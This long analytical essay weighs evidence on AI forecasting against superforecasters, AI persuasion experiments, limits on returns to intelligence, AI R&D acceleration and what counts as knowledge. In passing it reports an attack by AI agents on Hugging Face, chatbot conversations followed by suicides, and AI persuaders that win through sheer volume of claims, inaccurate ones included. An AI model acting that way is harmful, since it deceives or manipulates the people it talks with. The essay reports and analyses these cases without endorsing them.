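In February 2026 people were still ahead of AI at forecasting, but Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its community average by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions, people took the top two places and a bot came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%, but on 5 September AI systems finished first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. Entrants got more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they had been close. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

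One contest of this size involves a lot of luck, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Hindustan Times adds that a four-month contest can't test forecasts over several years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes recent tournament successes as more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

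The other main evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that in the spring, superforecasters averaged about 0.039 on questions taken from prediction markets, and the best AI scored 0.059. Someone who always gives 80% to the outcome that happens scores 0.040, and someone who gives it 76% scores 0.058, so the gap was equivalent to about four percentage points of confidence.

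By July the gap between AI models and superforecasters had probably closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from Cassi AI ranked slightly above superforecasters on market questions. Over all questions, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs (p = 0.41). But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation of how they would do now.

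Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices when it was shown those prices, so it may have been copying them. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions and found it no better than the market. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, also from the company, adds that Metaculus's professionals are not the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters, and that no AI company has accepted Good Judgment's invitation to a proper contest.

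The copying objection is a good one, but GPT-4.5 is an old model, and a system that only copied market prices couldn't profit by betting against them. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, though he is an extreme case, chosen because he won.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November, concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people at standard forecasting questions. But experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash.

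As of late 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about geopolitical events still holds, if "meaningfully" means by a wide margin. AI clearly trailed people earlier because the systems were weak, since the gap closed within about a year as they improved. If AI now stays level with the best people for several years, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a ceiling.

### How much headroom forecasting has

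The computer scientist Daniel Reeves thinks AI has little room to improve on human forecasters. In a 2010 paper, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that most events people want to predict are chaotic, like next month's weather, so AI will become only slightly better than people at predicting them. But he doesn't think this is evidence against superintelligence, since AI could stall at forecasting and still far surpass people at most other things. He compares doubting superintelligence on these grounds to calling AI unimpressive because it can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck.

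Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that leagues design sports to be unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Geopolitics isn't designed that way. Good forecasts improve on a guess of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points in Reeves's sports data, but Metaculus's professional forecasters improve on it by about 0.13. Forecasters also differ a lot in skill. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

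Alexander estimates the ceiling on AI forecasting using a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He gets a ceiling of 56 if he compares AI's possible gain to past gains from prediction markets, 65 if he compares it to those from elite forecasting teams, and 85 if he compares it to those from chess engines. He calls the arithmetic napkin maths and says AI did some of it. If good human forecasters gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, AI at those ceilings would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%.

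Small differences in accuracy are normal when events are partly random. If an event has a true probability of 60%, a forecaster who knows this gets an average Brier score of 0.24, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25. No one can do better than 0.24 without information about which way the event will go.

A small lead can be worth a lot if it applies to many decisions. If a market offers even odds on events whose true probability is 54%, someone who stakes 8% of their money on each of 1,000 such bets, one after another, will typically end up with about 25 times what they started with. In practice the opportunities run out. The developer who made $1.94 million told Alexander that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy money.

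### Persuasion

The strongest evidence on the other half of the forecast comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table shows how many percentage points the human persuaders moved opinions, compared with an AI chat about something unrelated, and how many points further the AI persuaders moved them.

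| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose their own topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

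The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages of about the debaters' length at about their speed (the difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Normally it wrote about 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims per conversation were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

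The AI won because it could say much more than a champion debater in the same time, not because it was better at choosing what to say in fifty words. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that people lose at chess because they are slow, though they apparently didn't expect speed to matter in persuasion. Speed might matter less in speech, since the debaters typed only about 34 words a minute and people talk several times faster. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers.

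In the fourth experiment, the audience could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

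These results undermine the reasoning behind the forecast, because trained people were not near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. But they don't refute the forecast, which was about persuading people to act against their own interest. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, as quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, had already dismissed similar tests, including one where people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the forecast is already failing, and cites suicides after long conversations with chatbots. Those cases don't compare AI with trained human manipulators. A direct test would have to try to persuade people to harm themselves in some way, which no ethics committee is likely to approve.

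Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have replied to either set of results. In early September 2026, they listed their most important essays in *At a glance*, and none is about AI forecasters or persuaders. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan defended their general view and looked forward to a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI together.

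They could reply that the right comparison is with people who use AI. The human persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments couldn't paste in text from a chatbot, and would probably have tied with it if they could have. But the original forecast allowed people only "simple automated tools". If the tools include the AI itself, AI can hardly ever outperform people, because every improvement in the AI also helps the people using it.

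## What slows the step from thinking to results

A chess program needs only a position and some computing time to find a good move. A researcher trying to cure a disease also needs cells, patients, money and permission, and a shortage of any of these can hold up even the cleverest one. *Returns to intelligence* are how much more can be achieved in the world with a given gain in intelligence. Returns diminish if each further gain achieves less than the one before. Many sceptics expect diminishing returns even if machines keep getting smarter, because they think experiments, materials, time and cooperation will run short.

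Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction $f$ of the time a project needs, and a machine does the thinking $s$ times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If thinking takes half of a project's time, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. If thinking takes 90% of the time, the project becomes nearly ten times as fast. Amdahl's law, which gives these figures, assumes that a smarter thinker doesn't change the rest of the work, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

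### Amodei's list of limits

The best-known list of these other inputs is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He compared intelligence to the inputs that economists study, such as labour and capital. An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and in the same way more intelligence may not help a project that lacks something else. He listed five things that could run short or get in the way:

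- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals don't grow faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, or too tangled to predict.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
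- Physical laws limit such things as the speed of signals and the energy that computing takes.

Amodei thought such machines could still do useful work despite these limits, though they would not transform the world within days. He expected the limits to be tight at first and to loosen as the machines found ways around them.

He thought the returns to intelligence were high in biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress, and that with many more talented researchers such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He noted that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests they depend on skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with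 it.

These are all discoveries that worked, though. An estimate of what cleverer biologists would have gained would also have to include the ideas that looked equally promising but failed in the laboratory.

Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI unchanged in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* gives his two reasons, which were an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face and the possibility that AI would soon improve itself without human help. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he had expected self-improvement to matter less than people imagine because of diminishing returns. He now worries much more about the speed, but the two positions are compatible, since even in 2024 he expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly and thought that other shortages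 would limit its effects.

### The atomic bomb and the transistor

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses Amodei's list to argue against Amodei's own forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. His main example in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The physicists at Los Alamos were about as impressive a group as any government has assembled. Yet the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos took only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium took 80%.

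The physics was a small share of the cost, but the plants would have been useless without it. The 4% also leaves out the scientists and engineers who designed the plants.

A better idea could also have made the plants cheaper. One of the Tennessee plants enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. Modern centrifuges do the same job with about a fiftieth of the electricity. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up on them, and engineers took years after the war to make them practical. Cleverer engineers might have done it sooner, but they would still have had to build rotors and spin them until they broke.

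Mukunda's other main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their data cover a little over forty years, so progress per researcher halved about once a decade.

Whether these returns are diminishing depends on the measure. Later doublings took more work but also added far more transistors. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300, and by the mid-2010s large chips had more than two billion. A doubling then took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but added about a million times as many transistors. Bloom and his co-authors counted researchers, so their figures don't show what smarter ones would have achieved.

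Mukunda argues that people use intelligence first where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting, and that intelligence helps less with the problems that remain, such as curing cancer. This is plausible as long as feedback on those problems stays slow, but researchers also invent ways to get feedback faster.

### Casado's argument that the world has to be run

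Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has a more radical argument. "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe," he said in a 2024 podcast interview, which Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, replays and disputes in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*. Shapira takes him to mean that simulating even pieces of the universe needs so much computation that no AI could become a superhuman engineer. Filled in, the argument might go like this:

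1. To engineer something new, a designer has to know how it will behave.
2. Many systems have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they do is to go through every step.
3. Computing every step takes more resources than letting the real system run.
4. So even a superintelligence has to build things and watch them, at the world's speed.

Stephen Wolfram calls the property in step 2 computational irreducibility. Rule 110, the eight-entry table that can carry out any computation, is a likely example. Nobody knows a formula that gives the millionth row from any starting row, so we have to work out the rows in between. By contrast, astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without following every atom in the Moon.

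Step 1 is the weak point, because an engineer doesn't have to predict everything. Shapira describes intelligence as hitting tiny, valuable targets in enormous spaces of possibilities. An engineer needs only one working design, and can choose one whose behavior is easy to predict. A bridge builder, for example, uses steel well below its breaking strain, where a few equations describe it accurately.

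Biologists have less choice because they have to work with existing human bodies. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because researchers couldn't predict what the drug would do in a living person. But even biology has shortcuts, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a folded protein without simulating how it folds. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Casado is right that the knowledge had to come from the world, but AlphaFold doesn't need a new experiment for every new protein.

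### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's 2008 story "That Alien Message" makes nearly the opposite claim, that an ideal reasoner could get far more out of each observation than scientists do. In the story, the average person is about as clever as a very clever person in our world. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and people gradually work out that they live inside a simulation. They infer the physics of the world outside from a small amount of data, and eventually outwit the much slower beings who run the simulation. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

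Suppose the frames are a tenth of a second apart and the apple starts from rest. It falls about 5 centimetres by the second frame and 20 by the third, which is enough to estimate its acceleration. Over that distance, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly the width of an atom, so no webcam could show which is right. Yudkowsky allows for this, saying only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, and perhaps not the favourite.

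He is right about simple laws, since AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score, would need very little data to learn them. But no real computer can run AIXI, and many useful facts don't follow from simple laws. Whether a compound damages the liver depends on details of human biology that evolution produced through billions of years of accidents, and three pictures of an apple contain almost no information about those details.

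A good reasoner may therefore need very little data to think of the right theory but much more to confirm it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012.

### A simulation of research

Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, built a simulation to find out how much intelligence speeds up research when every idea needs a test. It works like this:

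1. There are 100 real hypotheses, which may or may not prove useful. In most scenarios there are also up to nine times as many worthless ones.
2. The agent picks one hypothesis and tests it. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, however intelligent the agent is.
3. The result is yes or no. A yes makes the agent more capable and may open up further hypotheses that depend on the first.
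4. The agent continues until it has no real hypotheses left that it can test.

Luuk models intelligence as a single number, $\beta$, which is the probability that the agent picks the hypothesis that would bring the largest immediate gain. Otherwise it picks at random. A "regular" agent has a $\beta$ of 0.1, a "superintelligent" one 0.9 and an "oracle" 1. The table shows the average time each took to finish in five of his six scenarios.

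| Scenario | Regular | Superintelligent | Oracle | Speed-up, regular to superintelligent | Speed-up, superintelligent to oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 1.07 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 1.12 |
| Digital, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 | 1.09 |
| Physical, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 | 1.07 |

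Across all six scenarios, the oracle was only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as the superintelligent agent. Luuk takes this as a sign that more intelligence would add little, but the result follows almost entirely from how he set up the agents. If a share $r$ of the available hypotheses is useful, an agent picks a useful one with probability

$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

For the oracle this is 1, and for the superintelligent agent it is at least 0.9. The oracle can therefore be at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast as the agent. The simulated figure can be slightly higher because the mix of hypotheses changes during a run and each result is an average over random runs. If Luuk had given the superintelligent agent a $\beta$ of 0.5, the oracle could have been up to twice as fast.

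The oracle is also an imperfect planner. It always takes the largest immediate gain, even when a smaller one would open up better hypotheses later.

In the physical scenario without delays, the superintelligent agent does research almost nine times as fast as the regular one, which would cut a twenty-year programme to a little over two years. But in this model intelligence can't shorten the tests, so even the oracle takes about 96 times as long in the physical scenario as in the digital one.

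In the delay scenarios, ten important hypotheses need an approval that makes each digital test take 20 times as long and each physical test 5 times as long. The delays reduce the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular one because it wastes so little time on anything else. Luuk concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems may do and know before they try to limit intelligence.

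Luuk calls the fixed test time "the model's strongest structural commitment". He argues that a new experimental method needs testing too, which takes time. That is true when the method is first introduced, but a faster method then speeds up every later test, and he acknowledges that the simulation leaves this out. His agents also run one test at a time, and each test provides evidence about only one hypothesis.

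### Better experiments, workarounds and copies

Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. A laboratory that can test mixtures of samples needs only ten, because it can test half of them together, then half of whichever group is contaminated, and so on. Thinking of this method doesn't require knowing anything about which sample is bad, and none of Luuk's agents could do it.

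Mukunda's column compares Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, with the Wright brothers. In 1903 Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which let them learn from failures without building and crashing an aircraft each time. Mukunda uses the story to show that intelligence needs feedback, but it also shows that clever people can find easier ways to get feedback.

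Amodei expects machines to get around shortages in similar ways, for example by finding experiments on cells in a dish that can replace animal experiments. The hard part is checking that the replacement gives the right answers. If a drug takes ten years to show its effect on survival, researchers need about ten years of data at least once before they can trust a quicker measure.

Machines can also be copied. Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective computing power (the amount of hardware, adjusted for better algorithms) will grow ten-billionfold over the next decade if the trends of the past decade continue. Each copy of an AI running today could then become ten billion copies, more than the number of people alive. If we assume more cautiously that costs fall by three quarters each year, computing work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

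Copying researchers would solve much of the problem Bloom found, that of needing 18 times as many of them. It helps less when each experiment depends on the last. Ten such experiments that take a month each will take ten months, however many researchers there are. But a million researchers can pursue many such series at once, if somebody builds the laboratories. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology are independent enough for this.

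In a July 2026 essay on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith considers whether improving intelligence brings diminishing returns. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work changes little. Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds, but he still expects large gains, partly because AI can be copied and computers can take in so much data. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors using many small tricks that are spread among its employees and that nobody could write down in full. Smith suggests that AI connected to sensors throughout a factory could learn and improve such tricks. He may be right, but he gives no example of a factory where this has happened.

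### Faster research at Anthropic

AI research offers some evidence about how intelligence turns into results. The research organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

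Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where they estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. If both figures were right, and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would imply that AI was speeding up only about 55% of the work. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

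METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed evidence included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

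Even a clear result would be weak evidence about medicine or manufacturing. AI researchers can run many of their experiments on computers, so their field should have unusually high returns to intelligence, although each new generation of models still takes time to train.

### Whether an intelligence explosion would matter

Smith's November 2026 Noahpinion post, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes a debate about whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that each unit of progress has become more expensive. The podcaster Patel replies that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, by working ten times as fast and never stopping.

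Smith thinks this debate matters less than people assume. He grants that a sudden leap to godlike machines would be enormously important. But he argues that if some level of ability sets off an explosion, slowing progress by half would only delay it, for example from 2032 to 2037. He also doubts that AI safety research could keep up once the explosion had started.

Smith also doubts that people could tell an explosion from what is already happening. In three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. New technologies usually have little effect on an industry until they are good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then rises very quickly for a while and levels off. Smith calls these episodes "little local Singularities" and cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines.

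He underestimates how useful a five-year delay could be. Safety tests, laws and international agreements take time for the same reasons that drug trials do, and a government that has already started on them could finish more of them if the intelligence explosion comes later.

His other argument depends on how strong the bottlenecks are. If factories, trials and permits delay most of what AI could do, an explosion inside a few companies might look to outsiders like a run of good years in one industry after another. If machines can get around those obstacles quickly, or if the most important uses of AI need only computers, outsiders would notice the explosion.

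## What it means to create knowledge

A drug company that asks an AI system for a new antibiotic will be satisfied with a molecule that works, even if nobody can say why. Deutsch would say that the most important kind of knowledge, an explanation, is still missing. They could agree on everything the system did and still disagree about whether it created knowledge, because they use the word differently. People in this debate use "knowledge" in at least four senses.

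### Four senses of the word

Philosophers have traditionally treated knowledge as justified true belief. On this account, a woman knows that it is three o'clock if she believes it, it is true, and she has a good reason to believe it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions aren't enough. Suppose she reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but she is right by luck. Philosophers have since proposed many extra conditions, but knowledge in this sense still requires a believer. If a language model has no beliefs, it can't know anything, though a person who reads its output can. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) asks when such a reader has good enough reasons to believe it.

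The philosopher Karl Popper argued that knowledge can exist without a knower. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he describes a book of logarithms that a computer has calculated and printed. The book may sit in libraries for years before anyone opens it, and nobody may ever look at some of its figures. Popper counts even those figures as knowledge, as long as somebody could understand them, so he accepted that a machine's printout could contain knowledge no person had ever had.

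Objective knowledge includes theories, problems and arguments, and it can be false. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) summarises Popper's account of how this knowledge grows. People make a guess, which can come from anywhere, and then test and criticise it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it.

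Deutsch builds on Popper but thinks he paid too little attention to explanation. In a 2023 interview with Naval Ravikant and Brett Hall, Deutsch calls explanation the purpose of science. Explanatory knowledge can be false. Newton explained the planets' orbits by a force that acts instantly across space, and Einstein's theory has no such force. But Einstein kept the idea that the Sun makes the planets move as they do, and solved problems that Newton's theory had raised. For Deutsch, Newton created knowledge even though his theory was false, while the traditional account requires knowledge to be true.

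Mathematicians, engineers and investors often use a more practical standard, and count any result as new knowledge if it is new, correct and checkable. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) uses "new knowledge" in roughly this sense, to mean a new solution that people can use. It argues that a single solution can be worth billions of tokens if it applies widely. It also predicts that AI companies will use such solutions themselves or license them to partners, because new knowledge is worth more to people who don't have to share it.

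"Checkable" can mean checkable now or checkable eventually. In his introduction to the interview *Michael Nielsen*, Patel gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. Athenians rejected the idea because it implied that the stars should appear to shift during the year. They do, but nobody measured this until 1838, when Friedrich Bessel found a shift of less than a five-thousandth of a degree in one star. Astronomers had accepted the theory long before then for other reasons. A standard that counts only what can be checked now would have excluded the theory for centuries.

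### New to whom

"New" also has two meanings. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creative, for "psychological") from ideas that nobody has had before (H-creative, for "historical"). Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but many P-creative ideas have already occurred to someone else.

For example, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the RSA method of encryption in 1977. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same method in 1973, but GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. The three inventors were no less clever for coming second, because they didn't know about Cocks's work and had to find the idea themselves.

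It can be hard to tell whether a language model's idea is P-creative, because the training data may include it in an obscure paper that none of the users has read. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that many AI solutions to them have turned out to be less original than they appeared. A model that finds a proof independently has shown real ability even if mathematicians already had the result, but it has created nothing if it only repeats a forgotten proof from its training data.

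Open problems are therefore useful evidence. A model that solves one can't have copied the solution, although it may have combined published methods.

### Myth and axial tilt

For Deutsch, an explanation is a claim about something unseen that accounts for what people see. Myths make such claims too, so he needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, he proposes that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the same facts.

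His example is the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, the god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and releases her on condition that she returns every year. Each time she goes back, her mother Demeter, the goddess of the earth, is sad and makes the world cold.

The Greek myth that Demeter's sadness causes winter is testable. It implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but Australia is warm when Greece is cold. Deutsch thinks the deeper fault is that the myth's details have nothing to do with the seasons, so anyone can replace them. He invents a version where Persephone escapes and returns each spring to take revenge on Hades by cooling his realm, which pushes heat up to the surface and makes summer. This accounts for the same facts with almost the opposite story. If the Greeks had found out about Australia, they could have changed the myth to say that Demeter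 drives the heat from her hemisphere into the other.

In the modern explanation of the seasons, the Earth spins on a tilted axis that points the same way all year, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. A surface that leans away from a source of heat receives less of it, which anyone can check with a lamp. The explanation also predicts that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and it predicts how high the Sun gets. In Athens, the tilt of 23.4 degrees puts the midsummer Sun about 75 degrees above the horizon at noon. Flat ground then gets about twice as much sunlight as at noon in midwinter, ignoring the atmosphere. With a tilt of 10 degrees, the Sun would reach only 62 degrees, and the ground would get about 1.3 times as much sunlight as in midwinter. If both hemispheres had summer at the same time, the theory would be wrong,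 and changing the angle of the tilt could not fix it.

An explanation needs more than a lack of unnecessary details to be "hard to vary", though one reader on LessWrong thinks that is all the phrase means. Every added detail makes a story less likely to be true as a whole, which explains what is wrong with the marriage contract between Hades and Persephone. But "a wizard did it" has almost no details, and it is still a bad explanation because a wizard could have done anything else instead. Deutsch applies the phrase "a wizard did it" to forecasts that a statistical trend will continue, when the forecaster can't say what causes the trend.

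Deutsch doesn't equate good explanations with simple ones. He told Ravikant and Hall that physics determines what counts as simple, since the length of a program depends on what computers can do, and quantum computers changed that. Leike and Hutter criticized the Legg-Hutter score on similar grounds.

His own test has a related weakness. Nobody has a measure of how hard an explanation is to vary, and how hard it is depends on what else people know. Someone who had never noticed that slanted surfaces receive less heat could change the account of the seasons more freely. The test easily separates astronomy from myth, but two physicists could disagree about which of two serious theories passes it better.

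### Five hard cases

The table applies the four senses to five cases. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Case | Justified true belief | Popper's objective knowledge | Deutsch's explanatory knowledge | New, correct and checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eye lens shaped by natural selection | no | only by analogy | no | yes, if "correct" can mean that it works |
| A true sentence typed at random | no | yes, if someone could understand it | almost never | yes, if it is new and someone can check it |
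| A computer proof too long to read | yes, if people can rely on the software | yes | no | yes |
| A predicted protein structure | yes, for a biologist with reason to trust it | yes | no | yes, if experiments would confirm it |
| A correct proof from a language model | yes, for a reader who has checked it | yes | depends on the proof | yes, if nobody had proved it before |

Deutsch counts adaptations produced by natural selection as knowledge. For example, the lens of a fish's eye gets less dense from the middle to the edge, which focuses light more sharply than a uniform ball would. Fish don't know this, but mutations produced slightly different lenses, fish that saw better left more offspring, and the genes for good lenses spread. Ravikant summarised the idea to Deutsch by saying that knowledge causes itself to be copied, so a useful gene spreads much as a useful invention like fire does.

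But Deutsch doesn't regard genes as explanations. He said on a podcast by the software company Sana that the tools of Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* must have required explanatory knowledge, because too many parts had to fit together for genes alone to have produced them.

Deutsch holds that natural selection creates knowledge, even though it involves random variation and no understanding. Anyone who accepts this can't argue against AI by saying that mindless or random processes never create knowledge. They have to make the narrower claim that such processes don't create explanations.

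Suppose someone typing at random produces "there is water on Mars". The typist had no reason to believe it, so it isn't knowledge in the traditional sense. It seems to count as knowledge by Popper's standard, because people can understand it, but "there is no water on Mars" would count too. About 3 × 10³¹ strings of letters and spaces are as long as the true sentence, and nearly all are gibberish, so most of the work in creating knowledge this way would be picking out the good ones.

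Popper and Deutsch can't object to the sentence just because it began as a random guess, but they can object that the typist didn't criticise it, and that a lucky guess is worth little without criticism. Together, the typist and a reliable checker can produce new and correct results, though this could take longer than the age of the universe.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read, but programs can check it.

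The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting computer proofs introduces experiment into mathematics, because people have to trust that the machine worked. Such trust seems an acceptable justification, since people also trust long proofs by other people. Deutsch would still want to know why the colouring fails at 7,825 and not at some other number, which a 200-terabyte list of cases doesn't explain.

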